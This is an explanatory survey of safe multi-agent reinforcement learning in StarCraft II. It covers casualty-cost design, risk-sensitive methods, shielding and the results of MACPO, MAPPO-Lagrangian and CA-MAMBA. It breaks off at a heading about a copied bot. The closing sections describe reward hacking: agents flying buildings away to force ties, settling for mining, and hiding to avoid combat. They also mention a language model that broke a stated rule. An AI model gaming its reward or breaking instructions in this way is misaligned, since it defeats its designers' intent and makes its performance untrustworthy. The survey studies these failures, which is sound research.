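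In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot's cost increases when it enters forbidden areas, called hazards. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of tasks built on the shooting game Doom, has a close parallel for forbidden targets. In one task, the agent stands still with a rocket launcher and has to hit fast, distant enemies without harming neutral units nearby, and its cost rises with the number of neutral units it harms. Rockets take time to arrive, so the agent has to predict where everyone will be when a rocket lands.

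A StarCraft designer could remove protected units from the list of available attacks, just as SMAC removes enemies that are out of range. Marines could then no longer target the protected units, but an explosion aimed at another unit could still hit them.

Tomilin and colleagues also designed their tasks so that an agent can always avoid every cost. This isn't guaranteed under a casualty limit in StarCraft, because an outnumbered team may be unable to win without losing a unit.

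### Why hiding needs a cost

A simple count of casualties has a loophole because a team can avoid losing anyone by never fighting. Suppose a team can't win a certain battle without losing at least one marine, and the limit is zero. The best policy within the limit is then to do whatever damage it safely can and otherwise stay away until time runs out. In 2017, one of DeepMind's agents avoided defeat in a similar way by flying its buildings out of reach to force a tie.

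Shmueli and Shperberg therefore also add 1 to the cost for each surviving allied unit if a battle ends with enemies still alive, unless a unit died on the final step. The table shows how this rule works for a team of eight.

| Outcome | Units lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Win without losses | 0 | 0 |
| Win with two losses | 2 | 2 |
| Time runs out with all eight in hiding | 0 | 8 |
| Three die, five retreat until time runs out | 3 | 8 |
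| All eight die | 8 | 8 |

Hiding now costs as much as losing everyone. With a limit of zero, the team has to win every battle without a single loss.

The drawback is that the cost no longer measures only casualties. Once a team can't win, saving five marines by retreating doesn't change its cost, although most people would consider this safer than letting them die. An average cost near 8 can mean the team is either reckless or timid, and distinguishing the two requires a separate count of deaths. The exception for the final step also leaves a small loophole, because a hiding team that loses its first marine on that step has a cost of 1 instead of 8.

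The penalty doesn't always prevent hiding either. In Shmueli and Shperberg's tests, agents still learned to avoid combat when the weight on cost was too high.

### Avoiding the worst battles

Risk-sensitive learning looks at the worst results instead of the average. Its usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a return $X$ with a continuous distribution $F$,

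$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X \leq F^{-1}(\alpha)\big]$$

Suppose one team earns a return of 20 in eight battles out of ten and 5 in the other two, while a second team always earns 16. The first team has the higher average return, 17. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR averages only the worst fifth of battles, so the second team has the higher CVaR, 16 against 5. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the average over all battles.

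Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021) brought this idea to StarCraft II with *RMIX*. Each agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of just the average, then picks the action with the highest CVaR. A mixing network combines the agents' values during training, as in QMIX. Another network chooses $\alpha$ for each agent at every step, so agents can become more or less cautious during a battle.

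Qiu and colleagues report that RMIX significantly outperformed earlier methods on many StarCraft II tasks. But their goal was better coordination, and RMIX defines risk in terms of reward. SMAC's default reward ignores allied losses, so a team can avoid low rewards without avoiding casualties. Risk-sensitive learning can even encourage risk-taking. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that deliberately seeks risk, because aiming for the best outcomes encourages exploration.

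Cautious agents don't necessarily make a cautious team. Suppose each of two marines dies in 10 percent of battles. If they always die together, the team loses both in 10 percent of its battles. If they never die together, it loses one marine in 20 percent of its battles and never loses both. Each marine faces the same risk in both cases, but in the worst 10 percent of battles the team loses two marines in the first case and one in the second.

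*RiskQ* (2023) tests methods against a principle that addresses this problem: the agents' individual risk-sensitive choices should together form the best risk-sensitive choice for the team. According to its analysis, RMIX satisfies this principle only at $\alpha = 1$, where it is no longer cautious, and DRIMA, which treats risk from teammates and risk from the environment separately, doesn't satisfy it for CVaR.

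A designer could use CVaR for safety by applying it to the casualty cost and limiting the average losses in the worst fifth of battles.

### Rules in words and in logic

Writing a cost function takes expertise, and a new rule needs a new function. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let users write rules such as "Avoid blue obstacles, which indicate danger". A language model shortens the rule, and a smaller model turns it and a text description of what each agent sees into lists of numbers. The predicted cost for agent $i$ is

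$$\hat{c}_t^i = v_t^i \cdot \text{sim}(\text{rule},\ \text{observation}_t^i)$$

where $v_t^i$ is 1 if a language model judges that the agent has broken the rule and 0 if not. The second factor measures how similar the rule and the observation are in meaning. Training then puts a price on this predicted cost in the usual way.

The method never needs the true cost, so rules are easy to add, but any violation the language model misses goes unpenalized. Wang and colleagues tested it on grid worlds and simulated robots. Applying it to StarCraft would require a text description of each unit's surroundings. TextStarCraft II already produces a text description of the player's overall position.

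Rules written in temporal logic are precise but not easy to write. Signal temporal logic has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and measures by how much an agent keeps or breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is "always keep at least four marines at home", and the number at home is 6, 5, 3 and 5 at four moments. The margins are then 2, 1, −1 and 1. The smallest margin, −1, is called the robustness, and a negative value means the agent broke the rule.

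In SafeDiSTL, the cost of an episode is the size of the worst shortfall, here 1. The cost grows only when a violation is worse than any before it, so a second drop to three marines adds nothing. This suits a rule meant to prevent a single dangerous low point, but not a rule about how often something happens.

SafeDiSTL also calculates how strongly each agent's action affected the robustness and divides the cost accordingly. This requires a simulator that can compute how a small change in an action would alter the rest of the episode, which the StarCraft II engine doesn't provide. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on moving loads, navigation and traffic control.

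### Counting violations

Even with a fixed definition of harm, whether an agent is judged safe can depend on how the researcher counts that harm. For example, suppose two teams of eight marines each have a limit of two losses. The steady team loses two marines in every battle, both at the same step. The erratic team loses no marines in eight out of ten battles and all eight marines in the other two, one per step over eight consecutive steps.

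| Measure, over ten battles | Steady team | Erratic team |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per battle | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of battles over the limit | 0% | 20% |
| Mean cost in the worst fifth of battles | 2 | 8 |
| Losses over the limit, summed across battles | 0 | 12 |
| Step-wise violations, if one loss per step is acceptable | 10 | 0 |
| Longest run of steps with a loss | 1 | 8 |

Both teams satisfy the mean limit, and the erratic team has the lower mean. But only the erratic team exceeds the limit in individual battles. The mean doesn't show this because good battles offset bad ones. The eight battles without losses are a total of 16 losses under the limit, while the two disasters are 12 over it.

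A designer who cares about single battles can use a probabilistic constraint, one of the forms that Gu and colleagues list:

$$P\left(\sum_t c_t \leq d\right) \geq p$$

With $p$ = 0.9, at least nine battles in ten must stay within the limit, so the steady team passes and the erratic team fails. Unlike the average over the worst battles, this constraint treats three losses and eight losses as equally bad. Checking it also takes many battles. A team that loses everyone in 1 battle out of 100 has a 72 percent chance of completing SMAC's usual 32 test battles without such a defeat.

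Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, apply the limit to every step. They add up only the amounts above a threshold $\tau$, over all $K$ training episodes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\ c(s_h^k) - \tau\big)$$

Here $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. A safe step can't make up for an unsafe one, so this standard is stricter than a mean when every step matters, as when a robot must never hit a wall. It fits casualties less well. In the table, the erratic team's two disasters don't count because its marines die one at a time, while the steady team breaks the step-wise limit in every battle. With a threshold of zero, the measure counts all losses.

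*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes the longest run of unsafe steps as a measure of how severe a violation is. It compares two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total costs, though one stays inside for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. The measure divides the longest run by the length of the episode, takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages over batches. This makes sense for crowding or forbidden areas, where an agent can remain in violation. But a death happens in a single step, so eight marines that die in the same step count as a run of one.

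Evaluations of a finished policy also leave out the losses during training. Two agents may both end up losing two marines per battle, although one lost ten times as many as the other while learning. The simplest measure of this is the cost rate, the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. Losses in training matter if the experiment stands in for robots that learn in the real world, but not if it is only about simulated marines.

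Xiong and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. The proof applies to problems with a limited number of separate states, and its bound grows with that number. A StarCraft battle has far too many states for the bound to be useful.

### Checking each action first

A penalty for unsafe behavior doesn't rule out any action. Shielding instead checks each action before the agent carries it out, in training and in use, and replaces the action if a safety model predicts a violation. AlphaStar's limit on how often it can act is a simpler check of this kind because it needs no prediction.

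A useful shield has to look more than one step ahead. A marine surrounded by enemies may still be alive, but it may no longer have any move that is certain to save it. Xiong and colleagues call such states potentially unsafe and find them by working backwards from the end of the episode. If $\mathcal{U}_{h+1}$ is the set of states to avoid at the next step, the set for the current step is

$$\mathcal{U}_h = \mathcal{U}_{h+1} \cup \{s : \text{every action in } s \text{ may lead into } \mathcal{U}_{h+1}\}$$

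An action is safe if it can't lead into $\mathcal{U}_{h+1}$. In the algorithm, the agent chooses only among actions it currently believes to be safe. If it finds none, it ignores the cost and pursues only the reward.

How well a shield would work in StarCraft depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A shield that keeps a unit out of a forbidden area needs little more than a map and the unit's position. Crowding is harder to prevent because units move at the same time. Two marines can step towards the same empty spot, and each move looks safe on its own, so the shield has to check both moves together.

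Casualties are the hardest case because they also depend on what the enemy does. A strict shield would rule out every action that might get a marine killed, which in most battles would mean never approaching the enemy. A more lenient shield would allow actions with a low predicted risk, but some marines would still die.

Shmueli and Shperberg note that a shield's guarantees are only as good as its safety model. Wang and colleagues object that shields need pre-training or a lot of prior knowledge and don't carry over to new situations. A learned penalty needs no safety model, but it limits violations only on average. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore conclude that a system that can't tolerate a single violation would need a shield as well.

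## Can learning agents keep to a limit on casualties?

Learning agents can keep their average casualties within a loose limit in some small StarCraft II battles, but they almost never meet a limit of zero. Most of the evidence comes from Shmueli and Shperberg, who tested three methods on 12 SMAC maps. Two of these, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, learn only from battles in the game. The third, CA-MAMBA, is introduced in their paper and learns mostly in a simulator that it trains as it learns.

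### Restricting the update or pricing the cost

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. In its setting, each agent has its own costs and limits, and its cost at any step depends only on the situation and its own action. Teammates can still raise its later costs by changing the situation. For example, a car that runs a red light may not put other cars in immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the resulting traffic may cause accidents soon afterwards.

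In MACPO, the agents update their policies one after another in a random order, and each takes into account the changes that teammates before it have made. An agent searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward that stays close to its current one and within its cost limit. The method relies on this inequality:

$$J_C^i(\bar{\pi}) \leq J_C^i(\pi) + L_C^i(\bar{\pi}^i) + \nu \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar{\pi}^h)$$

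Here $J_C^i$ is the expected cost of agent $i$, $\pi$ is the team's current policy and $\bar{\pi}$ is the new one. $L_C^i$ estimates how the agent's own change affects its cost. The last term allows for what the estimate leaves out, including the teammates' changes, and grows as the new policies move further from the old ones. If all the agents change their policies only a little, each can therefore check that it will stay within its limit without knowing exactly what the others will do.

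Gu and colleagues prove that every update made this way keeps or improves the reward and stays within the limits. But the proof covers an idealized algorithm that measures how much each policy changes in every possible state. Also, with a discount factor of 0.99, $\nu$ is $4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2$ = 39,600 times the largest cost advantage, so only tiny updates would pass the test.

The practical version of MACPO uses the average change over sampled states and approximates the effect on cost by a straight line. It can therefore produce a policy that breaks the limit, in which case a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

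MAPPO-Lagrangian instead penalizes the quantity being limited, using a learned weight called the Lagrange multiplier, and relies on PPO's clipping to keep each policy change small. This is simpler to program and doesn't require the second derivatives that MACPO uses. Gu and colleagues describe MACPO's limits as hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's as soft.

In tests on simulated robots that had to avoid forbidden areas, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started from unsafe policies and quickly learned to keep to the safety limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, a method that ignores the safety limits.

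At the start of training, a casualty limit in StarCraft is harder to meet than a rule that keeps a robot out of a forbidden area. The robot can comply by barely moving, whereas an untrained army usually loses all its units. MACPO's proof that the limits hold at every update is of little help here because it assumes that the starting policy already meets them.

### A penalty for approaching a casualty

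Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, brought casualties into StarCraft training in another way. They used a barrier function, an idea from control theory. It gives each situation a number that is positive if the situation is unsafe, and the policy should make this number shrink from step to step. Their barrier counts dead units, with a discount for later deaths:

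$$B(s) = \text{dead}(s) + \gamma_B B(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. They set $\gamma_B$ to 0.5 after trying values from 0.4 to 0.99 on two maps. Training then adds a loss whenever the barrier fails to shrink fast enough:

$$L_B = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_s \max\big(0,\ B(s') - (1 - \lambda_B)\,B(s)\big)$$

$|S|$ is the number of states visited, and $\lambda_B$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the barrier should shrink.

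Suppose one marine dies at step 4, and $\text{dead}(s)$ counts only the deaths at that step. The barrier is then 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 over the four steps. If $\lambda_B$ is 0.1, moving from step 3 to step 4 adds 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to the sum, and the move before it adds half as much. The penalty thus grows as the death approaches. It is also short-sighted, since a death ten steps away adds only about 0.001 to the barrier. (If the count also includes units that died earlier, a smaller penalty continues after the death.)

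The barrier covers the whole team because a unit may die through its teammates' mistakes. Hazra and colleagues combine the barrier's loss with the usual loss for learning about reward. When the two losses would change the network in conflicting ways, the method removes from each change the part that works against the other. Otherwise, it averages the two changes.

In the reported tests on SMAC's hard and super-hard maps, the method more often reached win rates of 60, 80 and 90 percent than six others, including RMIX. On the easy maps, adding the barrier to QMIX improved the win rate only marginally.

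The paper also claims better safety, but for StarCraft it measures only the share of battles won and gives no casualty counts. A team could win more often without losing fewer units per battle. The paper defines a battle as safe if losses stay within a threshold, and its example of a suitable threshold is one less than the size of the team, so a team of eight marines could lose seven and still count as safe. Hazra and colleagues chose a loose threshold because some maps may be impossible to win without losses.

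They also propose a statistical test of how often a trained team stays below this threshold. Their argument requires more test battles than the policy has adjustable weights, which is impractical for a neural network with many thousands of weights.

The stated aim of this work was to find out whether information about casualties helps agents learn, not to enforce a limit. The results on whether it helps are encouraging.

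### Training in a simulated battle

CA-MAMBA (Cost-Aware MAMBA) sets a limit on casualties. It builds on MAMBA, in which a team of agents learns a simulator of its environment, called a world model, and trains its policy there. Shmueli and Shperberg added a prediction of cost to the world model, because a policy can't learn to avoid casualties in a simulator that doesn't include them.

The model keeps a summary of each unit's history, made up of a memory of 256 numbers and 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The variables represent what the memory can't determine, such as whether an enemy is about to come into view. During training, the model estimates them once from the memory alone and once from the memory and the unit's latest observation. Training brings the first estimate closer to the second, so that the model can later predict how a battle continues without any observations.

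Small networks attached to the summary predict the reward, the unit's cost and whether the battle continues. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The team plays a battle in the game and stores it with earlier ones.
2. The world model trains on short sequences from the stored battles.
3. Starting from moments in these battles, the model simulates the next 14 steps under the current policy, with predicted rewards and costs. Critics estimate what would happen after that.
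4. The policy trains on the simulated steps with PPO's clipped update.
5. The price on cost changes according to what the team actually lost in the game.

Each time a battle ends, the method simulates four new batches of steps for the policy to learn from, so it needs fewer interactions (steps in the game itself).

In step 4, the update for each unit multiplies the cost advantage by the cost weight and subtracts the result from the reward advantage. CA-MAMBA first rescales both advantages so that they vary by the same amount, so reward and cost count equally at a weight of 1, which Shmueli and Shperberg call parity. Suppose an attack is one standard deviation better than average for reward and 1.5 standard deviations worse for cost. Training makes this attack more likely at a weight of 0.5, where its combined advantage is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, but less likely at parity, where it is 1 − 1.5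 = −0.5.

Before they act, the units also exchange messages containing the sender's last action and part of its summary. Ordinary SMAC agents cannot exchange messages this way, so better information may explain some of CA-MAMBA's success. Shmueli and Shperberg tested removing the messages only on simulated robots. Without messages, the average reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on one task but did not fall on another.

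### What the team pays for

Each team's casualty cost, described earlier, was the number of units lost, plus the number still alive if enemies remained at the end and no allied unit died on the final step. Shmueli and Shperberg created this cost, which is not a standard part of SMAC.

They set two limits on each of the 12 maps, 0 and either 1 or 4, which makes 24 combinations. Nearly all the results are averages over three training runs. They come from battles during training, when the agents still act partly at random, not from separate tests of the finished teams.

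### Lower losses after fewer interactions

After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower average cost than both other methods in 23 of the 24 combinations and a higher win rate in 22. The methods tied on cost only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z with a limit of zero, where every team had the maximum cost.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had not yet won a battle in 22 of the 24 combinations. The comparison mostly shows that CA-MAMBA learns to fight sooner than they do. The table gives the average cost on four maps, with the win rate in brackets, and includes the other two methods after 50 times as many interactions.

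| Map | Limit | CA-MAMBA, 100,000 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 5 million | MACPO, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0 | 0.35 (97%) | 0.02 (100%) | 3.00 (0%) |
| 3m | 1 | 0.60 (96%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.27 (100%) |
| 2s3z | 0 | 2.28 (77%) | 0.28 (99%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| 2s3z | 4 | 2.98 (63%) | 0.18 (99%) | 1.94 (93%) |
| 8m | 0 | 2.05 (95%) | 0.90 (100%) | 8.00 (0%) |
| 8m | 4 | 5.03 (69%) | 1.10 (99%) | 8.00 (0%) |
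| MMM | 0 | 6.77 (60%) | 0.97 (99%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| MMM | 4 | 7.88 (55%) | 1.41 (97%) | 10.00 (0%) |

With enough training, MAPPO-Lagrangian loses far fewer units than CA-MAMBA did after its short training. After 5 million interactions, it lost fewer units and had a higher win rate in 18 of the 24 combinations. In the 23 where CA-MAMBA won any battles, MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed about 20 times as many interactions to match it on both measures. In five of these, all on maps where MAPPO-Lagrangian won almost no battles, it still had not matched CA-MAMBA after 50 times as many.

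CA-MAMBA used fewer interactions than MAPPO-Lagrangian but needed more computing time for each one. On the 8m map, it took about 16 hours for its 100,000 interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian took about 33 hours for 5 million, so it could complete roughly 2.4 million in 16 hours. Needing fewer interactions would matter most for robots or other systems where each real step is slow or dangerous. StarCraft is already a simulator, and it takes fairly little computing to run.

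### How many limits the teams met

CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 nonzero limits but none of the 12 limits of zero. MACPO also met 5 of the nonzero limits, but only after 5 million interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 5 of them after 1 million interactions and 8 after 5 million. It was also the only method to meet any limit of zero, which it did on 2m_vs_1z, an easy map where two marines fight one zealot.

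These counts are based on average losses per battle, so they don't show whether the team stayed within the limit in every battle. Staying below a limit also doesn't prove that the limit changed how the team fought. After 5 million interactions on the 8m map, MAPPO-Lagrangian lost an average of 0.90 marines per battle with a limit of zero and 1.10 with a limit of four, a difference within the variation between runs. If the limit of four had constrained the team, we would expect losses close to four.

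This is probably because reward and safety mostly go together in SMAC, since a team that keeps its units alive is more likely to win. A skilled team therefore loses few units even without a limit on losses. The penalty for losses may still have helped early in training, when the team was losing more than four marines per battle. Testing this would require a comparison with the same PPO method without the penalty, which Shmueli and Shperberg did not include.

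MACPO had the opposite problem. On four maps, including 3m and 2s3z, it won no battles when the limit was zero, but won 82 to 100 percent of them when the limit was 1 or 4. Its recovery step may explain this. With a limit of zero, a single casualty puts the policy over the limit, and the recovery step then doesn't use the reward that would teach the team to fight. A strict limit could therefore keep the team from learning to fight well enough to meet it.

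This explanation is uncertain, because MACPO did learn to win under a limit of zero on 2m_vs_1z and bane_vs_bane. MACPO was also originally tested on continuous movements and had to be adapted for SMAC's discrete actions, so the adaptation may be part of the cause.

The casualty measure is questionable on bane_vs_bane. Banelings are designed to attack by exploding, which kills them, so using them normally counts against the team. After 5 million interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian won every battle there but still lost about five of its 24 units.

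### What the price changed on 8m

Shmueli and Shperberg tested the effect of the penalty weight on cost by training CA-MAMBA on 8m with six different rules for setting it, each for 100,000 interactions. With the weight fixed at zero, the team ignores cost and serves as the comparison.

The average cost mixes losses in victories with the charge for battles that the team didn't win. If each battle it didn't win cost the full 8, we can separate them. For an average cost $C$, a win rate $w$ and an average of $\ell$ losses per victory,

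$$C = 8(1 - w) + w\ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell = \frac{C - 8(1 - w)}{w}$$

For the team with a penalty of zero, this gives (5.28 − 8 × 0.37) / 0.63 = 3.7 losses per victory. With the learned penalty, it gives (2.05 − 8 × 0.05) / 0.95 = 1.7.

| Pricing rule | Price at the end | Win rate | Average cost | Estimated losses per victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 63% | 5.28 | 3.7 |
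| Learned from simulated cost | 0.22 | 95% | 2.49 | 2.2 |
| Learned from real cost (standard) | 0.54 | 95% | 2.05 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at parity | 1 | 97% | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 0% | 8.00 | No victories |
| PID control | 8.28 | 0% | 8.00 | No victories |

The learned penalty therefore lowered the cost by helping the team win more often and lose fewer marines when it won. If the win rate had risen to 95 percent with losses per victory unchanged, the cost would have fallen from 5.28 to about 3.9. The remaining drop to 2.05 comes from losing fewer marines per victory. The split depends on which change we count first, but each accounts for a substantial part of the improvement.

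Another comparison in the same paper suggests a smaller effect. In separate runs on 8m, CA-MAMBA and a version without its cost-related parts lost similar numbers of units until about 150,000 interactions and ended about one casualty apart. On 1c3s5z, CA-MAMBA lost two to three fewer units at the end. Shmueli and Shperberg use these runs only to show how training progresses, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact size of the drop in the table.

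### Why the price can be too low or too high

The learned weight on casualties rises slowly because each battle changes it by only 0.00004 times the difference between casualties and the limit. A battle on 8m lasts about 33 steps, so 100,000 interactions amount to roughly 3,000 battles. With a limit of zero, even losing all eight marines in every battle would raise the weight to only about 3,000 × 8 × 0.00004 = 0.96, just short of equal weight with the reward.

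With a limit of four, the penalty for losses can rise at most half as fast, and it falls whenever the team loses fewer than four marines. This probably explains why CA-MAMBA missed that limit, at 5.03, although it reached 2.05 when the limit was zero. The formula above gives 3.7 losses per victory for the team with the limit of four, the same as for the team with no penalty. Over 100,000 interactions, the looser limit seems to have made almost no difference.

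Because the price never falls when the limit is zero, it also tracks the total cost in training. Shmueli and Shperberg don't report this total for StarCraft, but the final price on 8m implies a total of 0.54 / 0.00004 = 13,500, or about 4.5 per battle. MAPPO-Lagrangian still averaged 5.67 per battle after ten times as many interactions, so its total was almost certainly much higher, although its final result was better.

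However, CA-MAMBA doesn't always learn more safely. On one of the robot tasks, its total violation of the limit over the first million interactions was larger than MACPO's, although it also earned far more reward.

A high penalty weight causes a different failure. With a weight of 5, the team learned to avoid combat until time ran out, so it won no games and was penalized the full 8 for its survivors. PID control, which sets the weight from the current excess, its running total and its latest change, failed in the same way. Its settings came from the robot tasks, and on 8m they raised the weight above 8 within 600 interactions, before the team had learned to fight.

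A team may hide even though hiding carries the same cost as losing every unit. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that the weight on costs was already high before the world model had learned the task. Discounting may also encourage hiding. The limit counts all costs in full, but policy training discounts them by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a cost of 8 that comes 100 steps later counts as only about 2.9, while deaths in an immediate attack count almost in full.

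Results from the simulated robots also suggest that the learned penalty weight adjusted too slowly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, CA-MAMBA's speed-related cost was 3.6 times the tight limit of 5 when it learned the weight. When the weight was fixed so that cost counted as much as reward, all six runs ended within the limit at about the same reward. On 8m, however, the same fixed weight only reduced the cost to 1.75, so faster adjustment alone might not have met a limit of zero.

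### When simulated battles go too well

CA-MAMBA's policy learns from simulated costs, which were too low in 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg examined. On the 8m map, the simulated cost over 14 steps was 0.73, about a third below the comparable real cost of 1.08. Only three of the 18 runs were StarCraft battles, and the rest used the HalfCheetah robot. The comparison also assumes that real losses are spread evenly over a battle, although deaths often come in bursts.

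The paper shows that the gap has two sources:

$$J_C - \hat{J}_C = \sum_{t=0}^{13} \gamma^t \big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big)$$

$J_C$ is the real cost over the 14 steps and $\hat{J}_C$ is the simulated cost. $B_c$ is the average error in the cost of the current step. $B_V$ is the error in later costs caused by the model's wrong predictions of the next situation. On 8m, $B_c$ was less than 1 percent of the real cost per step, while the estimate of $B_V$ was much larger and in the direction of simulated costs being too low. The model could thus estimate the cost of the current step accurately on average, but it tended to simulate battles that went better than real ones.

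A designer might allow for the error by setting a stricter limit in the simulator. The paper derives how much stricter the limit should be, but this safety margin becomes useless once the average error in predicting the next situation exceeds 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 8m, the best available estimate of that error was an upper bound of 0.66 for each unit, far too high to guarantee anything about real losses.

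This is why CA-MAMBA sets its penalty for casualties from those in real battles. A penalty based on simulated casualties could stop rising while the team was still losing too many units. On 8m, the penalty learned from simulated casualties did end up lower, at 0.22 against 0.54. Casualties were 2.49 with that penalty and 2.05 with the one learned from real battles. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so the benefit of using real battles is plausible but not well established.

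A price based on real battles can't correct every error in the model. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with a safe action that earns nothing and an unsafe action that earns 1 but also costs 1. Suppose the model has never seen the unsafe action do harm and predicts a cost of zero for both. The value of the unsafe action in the simulator is then

$$1 - \beta \times 0 = 1$$

at any price $\beta$. The real cost keeps pushing the price up, but the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action. In StarCraft, this could happen if the model failed to recognize the situations in which units die. The low average error on 8m doesn't rule this out, because most steps involve no deaths, and the authors have not measured how often the model predicts the actual moments of loss.

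### A different cost, a different result

CA-MAMBA's lead in safety was less clear when Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams with their cost for crowding. They set the limit to zero and compared CA-MAMBA after 100,000 interactions with MACPO after 1 million on ten maps. CA-MAMBA had the higher win rate on nine maps but the lower cost on only four, with one tie.

MACPO won no battles on the five maps where it had the lower cost. On 3s_vs_3z, for example, MACPO's crowding cost was zero and CA-MAMBA's was 0.02, but CA-MAMBA won 97 percent of its battles. The crowding cost does not account for survivors, so a team can score well on safety without learning to fight. On 8m, CA-MAMBA did better on both measures, with a cost of 0.58 against 0.70 and a win rate of 71 percent against zero.

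### Enemies that aim for casualties

The casualty limits in these experiments apply to battles against SMAC's scripted enemy. An attacker could instead train an enemy team $\alpha$ to raise the casualty cost of a finished team $\pi$:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ J_C(\pi, \alpha)$$

Such an attack can leave the win rate unchanged. For example, a team that wins every 8m battle with one survivor has a win rate of 100 percent and a cost of 7.

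The penalty for surviving enemies is even easier to exploit. If one enemy keeps running away until time runs out, the team receives the full penalty of 8 without losing a marine. An evaluation under attack would therefore have to report marine deaths separately, because the penalty alone could make a harmless enemy look deadly.

CA-MAMBA's messages may be another weak point, because false information from one unit can reach all the others. Shmueli and Shperberg did not test their teams against either kind of attack. The learned penalty for casualties would offer no protection after training, since it only affects how the policy learns, so a trained team would keep fighting the same way even as its losses rose.

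## Do agents keep to the rules of the test?

A cost limit restrains an agent only in ways that its designer thought to measure. The agent can still earn its reward by doing something nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking breaks no rule, because the reward is the agent's only instruction. Breaking a stated rule is a separate failure, possible only for a system that can receive instructions and act against them.

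The clearest cases of reward hacking in StarCraft come from reinforcement learning agents that played the game, while the rule-breaking comes from a large language model that was writing a program to play it.

### Why flying away beat fighting

The 2017 DeepMind agent that flew its buildings out of reach got a tie, worth 0, in place of a loss, worth −1. If an agent that stays to fight wins with probability $p$ and loses with probability $q$, its expected reward is

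$$p \cdot 1 + q \cdot (-1) = p - q$$

If flying away still ends in defeat with probability $f$, its expected reward is $-f$, so flying away is better whenever $f < q - p$.

Suppose that fighting leads to a loss in 95 percent of games and a tie in the rest, while flying away fails in only 20 percent. The expected rewards are −0.95 and −0.20. An actor-critic agent could then learn as follows:

1. The agent starts with random actions and never wins, so a tie is the best result it has to learn from.
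2. In a few games it happens to lift its buildings and lasts until the time limit. The critic expected −0.95 and the result is 0, so lifting off has an advantage of +0.95 and becomes more likely.
3. Once the agent flies away in most games, the critic's estimate rises to about −0.20. Losing a fight now has an advantage of −0.80, compared with −0.05 at the start, so training discourages fighting much more strongly.
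4. If every fight ends in a win or a loss, fighting pays better than flying away only above a win rate of 40 percent. The agent has never won a game, and it now gets less practice at fighting.

The reward still ranked the outcomes correctly, since a win was worth more than a tie, but the agent couldn't win. Counting a tie as a loss would remove the reason to fly away, but an agent that never wins would then score −1 whatever it did and have nothing to learn from. SMAC can treat running out of time as a defeat because its default reward also gives points for damage dealt during the battle.

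### Why mining beat building an army

Blizzard's running score, which led most agents to settle for mining, has a deeper problem, because it doesn't reward winning at all:

| What the agent does | Immediate effect on its score | Possible later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its workers mining | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Trains another worker | None | Rises faster if the new worker mines |
| Trains a soldier | None | Falls if the soldier dies |
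| Destroys an enemy building | None | Fewer losses if this weakens the enemy |

A random order to the workers usually interrupts the only activity that earns an immediate reward, so an agent can quickly learn to leave them alone. A new worker brings a reward only after several correct steps, and a soldier may never bring one.

The agents that settled for mining could have scored higher. More workers would have brought in more minerals, so the lack of growth was partly a failure to learn. Ignoring the opponent was more consistent with the score. Even an agent that maximized it would use an army mainly for defense, because destroying the last enemy building ends the match and stops the mining.

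### Shortcuts in smaller environments

Gym-µRTS has a similar weakness. An agent that produces five combat units but never defeats its opponent earns 20 points for them, while one that produces two and wins earns 18 for the units and the win together. Training runs with similar rewards had uneven win rates, which shows that reward is an unreliable measure of winning, but this isn't a documented case of an agent producing units instead of trying to win.

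Shmueli and Shperberg's hiding teams in SMAC are a better-documented case, because they avoided combat despite a charge meant to prevent exactly this.

An agent's observations can also give it a shortcut. In early trials of Two-Bridge, the list of attacks revealed the enemy's position. Timeouts in the final version look more like a failure to learn than a way to exploit the reward, because running out of time earns a lower reward than losing every marine.

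### The copied bot

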